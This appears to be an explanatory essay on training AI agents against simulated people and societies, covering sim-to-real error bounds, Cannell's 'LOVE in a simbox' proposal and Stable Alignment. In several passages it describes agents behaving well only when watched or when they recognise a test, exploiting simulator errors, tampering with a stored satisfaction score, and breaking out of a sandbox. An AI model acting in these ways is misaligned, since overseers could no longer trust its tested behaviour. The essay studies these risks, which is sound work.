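# Learning the incentives of people and organisations from simulated interactions

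## What it means to learn incentives from simulated people

To negotiate, advise or sell well, an AI system has to anticipate how a particular person or organisation will respond to each thing it might do, and why. Learning this by trial and error takes far more conversations than real people can supply, so researchers propose letting the system practise on simulated people, also called user simulators. These are programs, now usually language models, that produce the human side of an interaction.

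"Incentive landscape" is a convenient name for what such a system must learn, but it has no settled definition. The nearest established term is "incentive structure", from the study of organisations. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, define it as the alignment or divergence of members' objectives and the consequences attached to their actions, such as rewards, penalties and performance measures. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly uses "payoff landscape" for the incentives that act on groups of AI agents. For a system that deals with people, the definition must also include their responses. The incentive landscape of a person or organisation is how their reactions depend on what others do to or for them, and the motives, payoffs and constraints behind those reactions.

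Suppose an AI agent sells machine parts to a manufacturing company. It deals with a purchasing manager, who needs the finance department's approval for large orders and whose boss can overrule her. The agent can offer a discount, and it sometimes has to report a late delivery. If the manager stalls, the agent can write to her boss.

Each move affects each of the three differently. A discount helps the manager if her annual review counts savings, while finance may care more about the quarter in which the payment falls. A late delivery may suit finance, which keeps its cash a little longer, but the manager vouched for the supplier and has to explain the idle machines. The effect of the letter to the boss is the hardest to predict. Barres and colleagues borrow a distinction from organisational economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over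 the decision, which rests partly on knowledge. The boss has the formal authority, but if he relies on the manager's knowledge of suppliers, she has the real authority, which the organisation chart doesn't show. He will then pass the letter down to her, and the agent will have made an opponent of the person who decides in practice.

Incentives are worth learning because they let us predict behaviour without seeing anyone's inner workings. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey and Langlois, 2020) gives exact definitions that apply to both humans and machines. Someone has an observation incentive for a variable if they could do better by seeing it before they decide, and an intervention incentive if they could do better by setting it at will. The manager has an observation incentive for the lowest price the seller would accept, and an intervention incentive for the delivery date, even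 though she can't change it. We can therefore guess that she will try to find out the price and press the seller about the date. This guess assumes that she is competent enough to do what serves her goals, and Carey and Langlois call such predictions imperfect.

### Reactions, words, motives and welfare

"Learning someone's incentives" can mean learning to predict their reactions, learning what they say they prefer, learning the motives that produce both, or learning what is good for them. Say the agent offers ten per cent off if the company commits by Friday to three years of supply. The correct prediction is that the manager will sign. In every email, she says she wants the lowest price. Her motive is to show savings in her review after a bad year. But a one-year contract at full price may be better for her, because demand for the company's product is falling and she will have to answer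 for the unused parts. A system that had learned only to predict whether she signs would be good at selling to her, even when the contract was bad for her.

What people say can differ from what they do even when they have no reason to hide anything. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) had 267 people choose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar pairs. One AI agent received only a person's earlier choices, and another received only the written instructions. The agent given choices matched 74% of the person's later choices, and the agent given instructions matched 71%. Two earlier choices were enough to predict as well as the instructions did. Much of this small gap came from the difficulty of writing, since instructions that an AI wrote after facing the same task predicted about as well as the choices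 did. People picked the better of their two agents no more often than chance. These participants had a financial reason to make themselves understood, whereas a purchasing manager dealing with a seller has a financial reason to hide how much she needs the parts.

Motives are harder to learn than reactions, partly for mathematical reasons. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that any observed behaviour would be the best choice under a large set of different goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a stronger result for people who do not always reason well. No amount of observed behaviour can uniquely separate what such a person wants from how she plans, even if the observer favours simple explanations. For example, a buyer who haggles for an hour over every order may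 want the lowest price and pursue it competently, or she may want to finish quickly and be very bad at ending conversations. Observing more orders will not show which is true unless the observer also makes assumptions about what people want or how they reason.

Even if both explanations fit everything she does, the difference between them matters to a seller when circumstances change. Stafford, in *Predicting human behaviour*, reports the argument that a model of the causes of behaviour can carry over to new situations, as the laws of mechanics cover both footballs and rockets, whereas a language model fitted to recorded behaviour has no such foundation. This is an argument from principle, and how far any one simulator carries over has to be measured, but it gives a reason to look for failures in situations the records don't cover. If the company's old emails contain no case of a supplier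 writing to the boss, for example, a model fitted to those emails has little relevant data to draw on when the agent considers doing so.

Even perfect knowledge of a person's motives would not settle what is good for them. Gabriel points out that people choose things that harm them out of ignorance, addiction or impatience, and that they lower their wants to fit what they have come to expect. If finance has always refused a manager's requests, she may stop making them and look content to an observer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a person who clicks on a link without benefiting from it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about those things but a poor target in themselves. The evidence is weaker still when the system has influenced the preferences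 it observes, a danger that *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises. If the agent offers a discount at the end of every quarter, the manager will learn to buy then, and her records will suggest that she prefers to buy late.

### Reward, policy and practice

The usual method for learning from reactions is reinforcement learning. The system acts, some procedure scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The score is called the reward, and training tries to maximise it. Training produces a policy, the rule the system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. For the selling agent, part of a policy might be "After a first refusal, wait two days and offer five per cent".

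What the agent learns about the manager depends on its reward. If it is rewarded for signed contracts, it learns to predict and steer her reactions, but the reward is the same whether a contract serves her or she will regret it. If the reward comes from her satisfaction ratings, the agent learns what she is willing to say. Her welfare can't be used as a reward until someone decides how to measure it.

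The simplest simulated manager is a set of explicit rules, such as refusing any discount below five per cent. *EAU* (2026) mixes such rules with a language model during training, because the rules give the designer control and a repeatable signal, while the language model talks more naturally but sometimes improvises answers or reveals what it should keep hidden. A role-playing simulator is a general language model instructed to act as a user. A fine-tuned simulator is a language model trained further on human-written messages, so that it continues a conversation from the user's side.

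Three training methods recur in this field, and they can be combined. Domain randomisation trains an agent across many randomly varied simulations, so that reality is more likely to fall within the range covered. The agent would meet companies with strict or lax finance departments, and bosses who delegate or meddle. In meta-learning, the system trains on many small learning problems so that it can solve a new one from few examples. In each simulated company, the agent would have to work out within a few emails who really makes the decisions. In self-play, a system trains without human data, against or alongside copies of itself. If one copy sells and another buys, they may well settle on a style of bargaining that real purchasing managers don't use.

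### The person as transition function

In reinforcement learning, everything outside the system is its environment. The environment's transition function gives the probability of each next situation, given the current situation and the system's action. Physics determines this function for a robot arm. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) explains that the person talking to a conversational system plays the same role.

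Here *o* is everything the agent has seen of the exchange so far, *a* is the message it sends, and *o′* is what it has seen once the manager has replied. Her way of reacting is then a set of probabilities, *P*(*o′* | *o*, *a*). Because *o* contains the whole history, she can reply warmly to a discount in March and coldly to the same discount in June, after the letter to her boss. The agent does not see everything that affects her reply. In the set-up of Suh and colleagues, each conversation has a hidden intent, a summary of what the user wants from it. The simulator and the language models that score the conversation are given the intent, but the assistant sees only the messages. The selling agent is in the same position if finance has frozen all spending until April and the manager prefers not to mention it.

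A simulator replaces *P* with a model of it, *Q*. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) place such models in a broader class they call text world models: given a situation and a possible action, the model predicts in words what would follow, such as a web page, a program's output or a user's reply. They stress that the prediction is counterfactual, since it concerns what would happen if the agent took the action. According to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the standard way to build *Q* from data is to train a language model on logs of real conversations, making the messages users sent as probable as possible given what came before them. The resulting model behaves like users in general and is hard to direct towards one particular user's purpose.

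Now let *J*(*π*, *P*) stand for the average reward that a policy *π* earns when the reactions come from *P*. Training in simulation looks for a policy with a high *J*(*π*, *Q*). The seller will live on *J*(*π*, *P*). The difference between the two is the sim-to-real gap:

*J*(*π*, *Q*) − *J*(*π*, *P*)

Small errors in *Q* can cause a large gap, because training reinforces whatever scores well in the simulation, including behaviour that scores well only because of those errors. If simulated managers never resent the agent writing to their boss, it will learn to do so on the first day. Suh and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a lack of variety in the simulation. Role-playing models tend to reply predictably, so *Q* is close to deterministic, while human users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose patience.

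### Practising, inferring and testing

Simulated people serve three purposes, which are easy to confuse because the same program can serve them all. Two of these are practice and inference. For practice, the agent bargains with thousands of invented purchasing departments to become good at bargaining. None of them has to resemble this company, provided the skill carries over. Inference means working out what this manager wants from what she has done so far, and a simulation helps by showing which supposed motives would have produced her actual emails. A model of the average buyer is of limited use here, because the aim is to learn how she differs from the average. Li and colleagues describe a simulator of this kind that represents a user's beliefs, goals and emotions instead of imitating the surface of their messages.

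In testing, simulated buyers are used to grade a finished agent, so any error in the simulator directly affects the grade. Buyers who are too cooperative will make a clumsy agent look competent, and its makers will have no sign of the problem. Barres and colleagues consider it an open question whether language models are valid stand-ins for humans in such tests. They also found that tests seldom include the conditions that make the purchasing department difficult. Of 522 prominent AI benchmarks, only 118 claimed to represent at least one of six features of organisational work, including authority and incentives, and almost none included work with colleagues.

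The most serious mistake is to confuse practice with testing. If an agent trains against a simulator and then scores well against the same simulator, the score shows that training worked, but not that the agent has learned the incentives of real people.

### Two questions for every case

The first thing to check in any such project is the source of the simulator's knowledge of people. That source may be rules a designer wrote, the text a language model was trained on, logs of what many users typed, or the record of one particular person. A language model playing a purchasing manager draws on what people have written about purchasing managers, which may not resemble what purchasing managers write to suppliers. Logs record what users themselves typed, but only in the situations that arose.

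Li and colleagues observe that the field mostly measures the fidelity of simulated users against other simulated users or language models' scores, and rarely evaluates them directly with human participants. A reported gain may therefore reflect agreement with the evaluator. *MIMESIS* (2026), for example, presents a user simulator trained on human conversations, and proposes judging simulators by both their fidelity to human interaction and how well the policies trained on them transfer. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with the general model GPT-5.5 on all nine users held out from training, but those users were also models.

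## Why simulation could replace most real interactions

A language model learns about people mainly from text they wrote, and then from training scores that stand in for human judgement. This can teach it what a purchasing manager is likely to say, believe or want, but it gets very little practice at saying something to her, seeing what she does and adjusting. If social skill needs such practice, developers must either hire many people for the model to practise on or find a substitute they can produce in bulk, such as simulated people.

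The argument for simulated people therefore depends on four claims: a model does not learn how to influence people from text, it does learn this through practice, practice with real people costs too much, and what it learns from simulated people carries over to real ones.

### Predicting people and influencing them

Suppose a collection of old sales emails shows that suppliers who wrote to a manager's boss usually got the contract. A model trained on these emails will correctly predict a contract when it reads such an email. But perhaps experienced salespeople wrote to the boss only when the deal was nearly done and needed a signature. If the selling agent instead writes to the boss after a first refusal, it will hurt its chances. The emails don't include the reasons for sending them, so they can't show what effect writing to the boss would have in other circumstances.

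Reed (2026) adds in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most kinds of work, the available text consists of descriptions, commentary and advice, with no record of the steps. A model may therefore write well about the strategy of a board game but play the game badly. Reed makes an exception for tasks that people carry out in text, such as programming. Buying machine parts by email is also done in text, but purchasing departments don't publish their correspondence, whereas programmers publish a lot of their code.

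Still, training on text gives a model some ability to act. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* points out that this training turns observations directly into behaviour: a model that has learned to predict the letter "a" in some context will write "a" there. Humans have no such mechanism. Someone who watches a good negotiator still has to work out how to do the same. A model that has read many skilful letters can write one without ever having sent any, but it hasn't learned which letter would work on a particular reader.

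Practice may also matter less than the argument supposes. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions because they deployed more information, faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human reply speed and message length. So a model can be very persuasive without unusual social skill. But supplying more facts won't reveal that the boss passes every letter down to the manager. The case for practice still holds for finding out who decides and what each person stands to lose, because a seller has to try something and watch what happens.

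### What practice costs

Reinforcement learning needs a great deal of experience. DeepMind's AlphaStar could not learn the video game StarCraft II by reinforcement learning from scratch. According to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, it first had to imitate 971,000 games played by humans, about 18.5 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game, before learning from its own trial and error.

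By 2021 Waymo's driverless-car software had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads, a ratio of a thousand to one, according to Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed the same pattern on a much smaller scale in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*. They built an assistant that offers unprompted reminders and suggestions, trained it on 1,000 simulated people, each with a simulated week of activities, and then tried it on 34 real participants.

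Matching AlphaStar's scale with hired people would take 971,000 conversations, or about 162,000 hours at ten minutes each. At $20 an hour that comes to $3.2 million, which a large AI company could pay. But a person hired to play a purchasing manager doesn't have a real manager's incentives, such as an annual review to worry about. Real managers do, but they take hours or days to answer, the consequences of a contract take months to appear, and the agent's early mistakes would harm them. Much of the money would also have to be spent again whenever the agent changes, because recorded conversations only show how people reacted to the old policy's messages.

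How much practice an agent needs with each person depends on what it has already learned. In Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, says that a system in a narrow domain can memorise rules of thumb, but one with many different tasks or little data has to "get more out of less", for example by picking up a new task from a couple of demonstrations. A selling agent trained on one manager would memorise what works on her and have to start again when she left. An agent that had learned how to work out managers' incentives would need only a few exchanges with her successor. Simulation is useful if it teaches this general skill. But an agent can also memorise its simulated buyers, so developers have to test it on buyers it did not train with.

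### Nineteen questions

Suppose that managers come in 1,000 equally common types, and that the agent has learned in simulation how each type reacts to everything it might do. It then needs real interactions only to find out a new manager's type. About ten reliable yes-or-no answers could be enough, because each can halve the number of remaining types. Her type amounts to log₂(1000), or about 10 bits, and each answer supplies at most one bit.

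Now say that one answer in ten is wrong at random, because she misreads the question or is in a hurry. Each answer then supplies at most

1 + 0.1 log₂(0.1) + 0.9 log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.53 bits.

Dividing 9.97 by 0.53 gives 18.8, so the agent needs at least 19 questions to be nearly certain of her type. That minimum assumes each question splits the remaining probability in half, and a practical procedure would need a few more. But a written reply can give more information than a yes or a no, so one indignant email about the letter to her boss may answer several questions at once.

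Without the types, the agent would have to learn each reaction separately. If it wants to know how a person responds to 200 possible moves, trying each one once takes 200 interactions and leaves about a tenth of the results wrong. Trying each three times and taking the majority result requires 600 interactions and still leaves about 3% wrong. With the types, the agent needs far fewer interactions because it has already learned which reactions go together. Going from 1,000 types to a million raises the minimum number of questions only from 19 to 38.

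Xuan and colleagues' assistant divides the work similarly, as do other systems that infer a person's preferences from a few exchanges. It learned from the simulated population how people express preferences about things like timing, autonomy and style, then adjusted to each user from simple feedback. Participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses, and their satisfaction and trust rose over several sessions. The comparisons with untuned and direct-response versions suggest that the method helps, but they don't measure how many real conversations it replaces.

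This assumes that the true type is among the 1,000. Suppose the manager is about to resign and wants only a quiet last month, and no simulated manager was in that position. The agent will still settle on whichever type reacts most like her, and further answers may make it more confident. To notice the mistake, it has to keep checking its predictions. If it has the right type, she should contradict about 2 of its next 20 predictions. Six or more contradictions would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so they would be good reason to suspect that no type fits.

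*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves a related result about training across many simulators. If there are finitely many simulators, or if they vary smoothly enough, the trained policy's total loss relative to the best policy for the real environment grows more slowly than the length of the task. Over a long relationship, the average loss per exchange from having to learn whom one is dealing with therefore becomes negligible. This result too requires simulators that cover the real case.

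### What a wrong simulator costs

Even the right type may react slightly wrongly in the simulation. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, gives an upper bound on the damage such errors can do. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states it for endless tasks in which later rewards count for less. A simpler version holds for conversations with a fixed number of turns.

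Suppose an agent with a fixed policy talks to either a real manager or a simulated one for *H* turns. On each turn, the agent sends a message and earns a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on the conversation up to and including that message. Suppose also that, whatever has happened so far, the two managers' probabilities for any set of replies differ by at most *e*. The largest such difference across all sets of replies is called the total variation distance. If *e* is 0.05 and the real manager would refuse an offer 40% of the time, the simulated one would refuse it between 35% and 45% of the time.

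Now imagine the real and the simulated conversation running side by side, with their replies matched as often as the probabilities allow. On each turn, two conversations that are still identical part with probability at most *e*. After *t* replies, the chance that they have parted is therefore at most *te*. Identical conversations earn identical rewards, and conversations that have parted earn rewards that differ by at most 1 on each turn. The first reward comes before any reply, so it has no error. The expected error is at most *e* on turn 2, 2*e* on turn 3 and (*H* − 1)*e* on turn *H*. If *J* is the expected total reward over the conversation, adding these up gives

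|*J*(*π*, *Q*) − *J*(*π*, *P*)| ≤ *e*(0 + 1 + … + (*H* − 1)) = *e*·*H*(*H* − 1)/2.

With *e* = 0.05, the predicted total can be off by 2.25 out of 10 in a ten-turn conversation and by 9.5 out of 20 in a twenty-turn one, so doubling the length more than quadruples the possible error.

This formula is too pessimistic for long conversations, because two conversations that have diverged can't diverge again. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of conversations that stay identical, at least 1 − *e* of which remains after each turn. In the same example, their method lowers the limits to 1.97 and 7.17. The difference grows with the length of the conversation. At 41 turns, the simple formula allows an error of 41, which is the highest possible total, so it no longer rules anything out.

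Many negotiations earn a single reward at the end, such as a signed contract. For these, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives a limit on the error in the predicted reward of *He*, plus any error in judging the outcome. With *e* = 0.05, this is already 0.5 after ten turns, on a scale from 0 to 1. But an agent that only has to choose between options can use rougher estimates. The same paper shows that it will choose correctly whenever the best option beats the next best by more than twice the error, so even a crude simulator can rule out a clearly bad option, such as insulting the manager.

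Keeping *e* small is hard for written replies. If a simulated manager ends every email with "Warm regards" and the real one never does, the total variation distance is 1 from the first reply, even though the phrase may not matter. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that when learned models fail badly in practice, the likely cause is single-step error that already violates the theory's requirements, rather than accumulation over many steps. For the selling agent, it makes more sense to measure *e* on whether the manager accepts, refuses, delays or stops answering. This is valid only if nothing else in her replies affects the agent's later messages, her later reactions or the reward.

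### Training seeks out the errors

The calculation so far kept the policy fixed, but training chooses a policy by its score in the simulation. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that scores best in the simulation can fall short of the best policy in reality by up to twice the fixed-policy error. The loss can be double because the simulated score may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. In the ten-turn example, Lobel and Parr's tighter limit of 1.97 allows a loss of just under 4 out of 10.

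Overrating is the more common problem in practice, because training selects for it. Suppose ten sales tactics are all truly worth 0.5, and the simulator rates each one 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Its errors average zero, but there is a 99.9% chance that at least one tactic gets 0.6, and training will settle on such a tactic, whose score is 0.1 too high. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this simulation optimisation bias and shows that it arises even when the simulator's errors are unbiased.

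With more training, an agent also finds rarer mistakes in the simulator. If the simulator badly overrates one tactic in a thousand, an agent that tries ten tactics has about a 1% chance of finding one that is overrated. An agent that tries ten thousand will almost certainly find one, and training will then reinforce it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

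Errors are likely to be largest where no human data exists. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the simulation lemma, in which the error also grows as the trained policy departs from the policy that collected the data. If the logs contain no letter to the boss, the simulated reaction to one is a guess, and a small *e* measured on the logs doesn't show that the guess is accurate. If the guess is too harsh, the agent avoids the letter and at worst misses an opportunity, but if it is too kind, training steers the agent towards the letter, and so towards the situations with the least data.

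According to the survey, some methods therefore simulate fewer than ten steps at a time. The selling agent could start from a real email exchange and simulate only the next few replies. Developers can also grade the agent using a second simulator, though two simulators built from similar language models may make the same mistakes. Developers can only know whether a tactic works from real reactions, and some assistants that improved against simulated users did not improve for real ones.

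### Can a simulator teach a model anything new?

The strongest objection to the whole scheme applies when the simulator is itself a language model. Whatever it reproduces of human behaviour came from its training data, so having it play 1,000 managers adds no fact about managers that it lacked. The data processing inequality makes this exact. Let *X* be how real managers behave, *D* the data that went into the model, and *S* the conversations that the model generates. If *D* is the only link between *X* and *S*, then

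*I*(*X*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Inventing the managers at random doesn't help. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) notes that internal randomness can change how a model explores but adds no information about the source by itself. It concludes that synthetic data can be effective only when outside signals enter the process, for example from a real environment or a program that checks answers.

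The inequality is correct, but it concerns what a reader with unlimited computing power could extract. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play from the rules of its games and a learning algorithm, without any human games. By the usual measures of information, it learned next to nothing, because the rules already determine what good play is. Finzi and colleagues propose measuring the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract, and show that computation can increase this quantity. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) likewise argues that computation cannot create information about an outside mechanism but can make existing information more accessible.

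Practice in simulation can turn knowledge into skill. A model may have learned from novels and advice columns that people resent being bypassed, yet still write to a manager's boss in the middle of a negotiation with that manager. Simulated negotiations in which the letter backfires can teach it to apply what it already knew. But the difficulty has to be right. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that a model improves on its own data only if the data are neither too simple nor too hard for its current stage. A model learns almost nothing from a simulated manager who accepts every offer or refuses at random.

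The comparison with AlphaZero is too favourable to simulation, though. Understanding AI points out that a computer that wins at chess has won the real game, whereas a car that drives well in a simulation has solved a different and probably easier problem. If a language model simulates purchasing managers inaccurately, practice will make the agent better at dealing with the simulated managers, but not necessarily with real ones.

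Practice also can't supply facts about a particular manager. The 10 bits that identify her type have to come from her answers. The agent can learn from simulation what to ask and how to interpret the reply, but not that her finance department froze spending last week.

Reed takes this further and argues that some preferences don't exist until people act in a market. The manager may not know what she would pay for a new kind of part until someone offers it to her. Reed admits this argument is speculative, and uses it against the idea that AI could become superintelligent inside a data centre with little contact with the economy. An agent that still deals with real people can make the offer and learn from the answer.

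Reed's other worry is harder to answer. Without real outcomes, developers can't measure whether an agent is getting better at the skill or only at the test. Waymo could check and improve its simulator because it had driven millions of real miles, and checking simulated people takes real data too. Estimating how often real managers refuse one kind of offer, to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, takes about 370 real replies if the true rate is 40%. The builders of a simulator can use the same replies to prepare the agent for everyone it will deal with, but they will have to collect new ones when managers change how they buy.

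## Training in simulated societies: LOVE in a simbox and Stable Alignment

A selling agent that practises on simulated managers meets them one at a time, and they have no lives outside the negotiation. Developers could instead simulate a whole society, whose members deal with one another and live with the results. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, proposes raising AI systems in closed simulated worlds. Developers could then test whether the systems care about others before letting any of them act in the real world. "Simbox" is short for simulation sandbox, and LOVE stands for Learning Other's Values or Empowerment. The post is a design sketch and reports no experiments.

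### Empowerment

Cannell thinks that learning what others want is the easy part. An agent that has to cooperate and compete to survive must predict its neighbours, so its model of the world will come to include their goals. This is hard to reconcile with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that what someone wants can't be separated from how they plan using their behaviour alone. But Cannell doesn't need the agent to know anyone's goals in detail, because it could promote their empowerment instead.

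Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Let *A* be the action, *S′* the situation that follows, and *I* the same measure of shared information as in the data processing inequality. Then empowerment is

max *I*(*A*; *S′*),

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the action. If every action reliably leads to a different result, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. A purchasing manager who can choose among eight suppliers, with a different result from each, has 3 bits of empowerment. If she signs an exclusive contract for three years, she has 0 bits as far as suppliers are concerned. An agent that cared about her empowerment would therefore hesitate to sell her the contract, even if it didn't know whether she valued low prices or fast delivery. More options help with almost any long-term goal, which is why Cannell accepts empowerment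 as a stand-in for values. He cites work by Franzmeyer and colleagues (2021) as a demonstration of the basic idea in simple environments.

Empowerment fails as a stand-in when someone is better off with fewer options. If the contract is cheap and demand for the company's product is steady, for example, the manager may be glad to sign. In Bayesian Investor's *Blog post review* (2022), the blogger Peter McCluskey is willing to believe that empowerment captures more than 95% of human activity, but he adds that this doesn't guarantee an AI will help him by maximising what it sees as his empowerment.

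Empowerment also drives the agents while they are young. A complicated world offers few clear rewards, so each agent starts by seeking its own empowerment, as Cannell believes humans and animals do. It explores, acquires skills and learns to predict others. By the time it grows up, it must have replaced this selfish goal with the goal of empowering others. If the change comes too early, the agent doesn't yet understand others well enough to help them. If it comes too late, the developers have an agent that is both capable and selfish.

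To make the change, something must connect the part of the network that represents other agents' goals to the part that sets the agent's own. The network organises itself as it learns, so nobody knows in advance where the part that represents others' goals will be. Cannell thinks evolution solved this problem with crude inborn detectors. A newborn's face detector responds to little more than a smiley-like pattern, but it is active at the same times as the better circuits that develop later, and the brain can use this correlation to find them. Developers could instead train a first generation of agents, locate the right circuits with debugging tools, and build a trimmed copy into the next generation as its detector. McCluskey doubts that an AI's goals will take a form so easy to modify. He also points out that evolution may have spent half a billion years finding the right inborn nudges.

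### Varying the simulated minds

An agent that grew up among neighbours who all wanted gold might just learn to hand out gold. In a discussion of the idea, Cannell said that the other agents, their values and their situations should therefore vary widely. The agent would then learn to find out what each new acquaintance wants and help with that, and it would treat humans the same way.

An earlier LessWrong post about alignment and deep learning made a similar proposal. One artificial agent has to work out another's goal, and it is scored on how well it fulfils the goal the other agent had at the start, so it gains nothing by changing that goal. The post compared this to a robot hand that OpenAI trained across simulations with varied physical properties, after which it could work in the real world. The proposal applies domain randomisation to minds, and the skill it aims for is a form of meta-learning.

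An engineer can measure a real object's friction and weight and check that they fall within the simulated range, but there is no list of all the ways minds differ to check against. One commenter gave the example of a smoker who wants to quit. If no simulated agent had an addiction it wanted to lose, the AI might conclude that the smoker wants to smoke and complain about it. The designers would have to think to include such agents.

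Another reader asked where the score would come from in the real world, since each agent's goal is known exactly in the simulation but a person's goal can't be observed directly. The author hoped that the AI's learned model of human values could provide the score, but a mistake in that model would then misdirect everything the AI learned afterwards.

### The final tests

Cannell would test agents in situations where their choices greatly affect others. Panels of human judges would watch and score the agents, and programs trained to predict the judges' scores would score more cases. The judges could also inspect the agents' thoughts. The agents wouldn't receive the scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges.

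The worlds would become richer over time. The simplest could be a text adventure run by a language model, later ones might resemble Minecraft, and the most elaborate would be fantasy worlds in which magic replaces technology. In one final test, an agent that has gained power over its whole world must choose between keeping that power forever at the others' expense and giving up its own life to revive and permanently empower them all. Cannell also suggests letting the other agents judge the winner. Developers would copy these agents, living and dead, out of several finished worlds and ask each one which world it would like to return to. More of them should choose a world whose winner cared about the others than one whose winner ruled for itself.

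The agents don't see the scores, but the developers do, and they keep the designs that score well. Suppose they test 300 designs, of which one is altruistic and always passes, while each selfish design has a 1% chance of passing by luck. About three selfish designs will also pass, so a passing design has about a one in four chance of being altruistic. More tests help if their errors are independent, but a design that makes agents generous only when others are watching could pass in many different worlds.

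### Keeping the agents ignorant

An agent that believes its life is a test has a selfish reason to behave well, so the judges couldn't tell whether it cared about anyone. Cannell therefore wants the agents never to suspect they are being tested. They would be born and die in worlds without advanced technology, and would have no words for computation or simulation. He argues that intelligence alone wouldn't let them work out the truth, since a genius raised in a village around 400 BC would at best have become a Plato.

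Cannell worries more about religion than about escape. Human societies have repeatedly come to believe in an afterlife with divine judgement. Simulated societies might too, and that belief would affect their behaviour much as knowing about the test would. The designers would therefore have to write belief systems in which no god rewards altruism. Cannell takes some hope from Confucianism, which had little interest in an afterlife. McCluskey thinks this worry shows that Cannell expects AIs to resemble humans too closely.

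One commenter objected that an advanced AI could easily guess that it was inside a computation, and that even without evidence of this it could behave well for a long time just in case. Cannell replied that for much of history people believed the mind was separate from matter, so human-level agents need not realise that their own minds are computations. This reply applies to agents of roughly human ability with a restricted education, but not to much more capable ones.

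McCluskey sees a practical problem in choosing the size of the simulated world. An agent in a small, poor world may show less ambition than it would in ours, but an agent in a world that appears vast may try to build a planet-sized computer and find that it can't. He is fairly confident that researchers could prevent an agent from breaking out of the simulation if that were their top priority, but he is moderately worried about cases where they have to trade it off against other goals.

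Today's language models don't meet Cannell's condition, because their training text is full of computers, simulations and discussions of AI tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one test and one real case at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans and 50% for guessing. A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently in one, but its good behaviour in simulation is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. For example, a selling agent that recognised simulated managers could be honest with them and still bully real ones.

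### Would care extend to humans?

Humans might guide the first simulated populations, but afterwards they would only watch. A commenter therefore asked whether the training would leave the agents unprepared for humans. Cannell answered that a wide enough range of simulated agents would teach a general form of care. He pointed out that people feel for animals and even for imaginary creatures, which suggests that human altruism rests on a very general ability to recognise agency.

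The commenter replied that a simple animatronic robot also gives him a strong impression of agency, and that an AI devoted to empowering such robots would be doing the wrong thing. So a general mechanism can extend care to too many things as well as too few. McCluskey asks what an AI that loved everything it classified as human would do about mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. The AI might pass every easy test and still press him to accept a copy that he didn't consider good enough.

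He also thinks that a simulated village would be enough to reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but that a larger society would be needed to show how an agent treats outsiders. This matters because humans would be outsiders to any agent that grew up in a simulation.

A harder problem is that different goals can produce the same behaviour while the agent stays in the box. In the discussion of the earlier post, a commenter imagined a program that stores a simulated user's satisfaction as a number in the computer's memory. An agent that wants the user to be satisfied and an agent that wants the number to be high will act identically until one of them can change the memory directly, so no test of behaviour inside a secure simulation could distinguish them. Cannell's judges would have to inspect the agents' minds to tell them apart, and McCluskey is unsure how practical that would be.

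Testing in a closed world is therefore better for exposing bad designs than for certifying good ones. Developers would have good reason to reject a design whose agents betray their simulated neighbours, but agents that help their neighbours might still treat humans differently. McCluskey expected the approach to fail by default, either because it needs too much computing power to compete or because developers release systems after too little testing. In a later comment on the post, he still said the simbox idea was a valuable guide for testing AIs, even if the rest of the proposal proves wrong.

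### Stable Alignment

In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a much simpler society and had humans judge the result. They trained a small language model on records of discussions among larger ones, a method they named Stable Alignment. The small model never took part in the discussions, because training models on their own output can degrade them.

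The society, SANDBOX, had 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid. Liu and colleagues ran three versions, using OpenAI's text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. The agents discussed 9,662 controversial questions from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. Liu and colleagues' examples of risky questions include how to steal from a cash register without getting caught.

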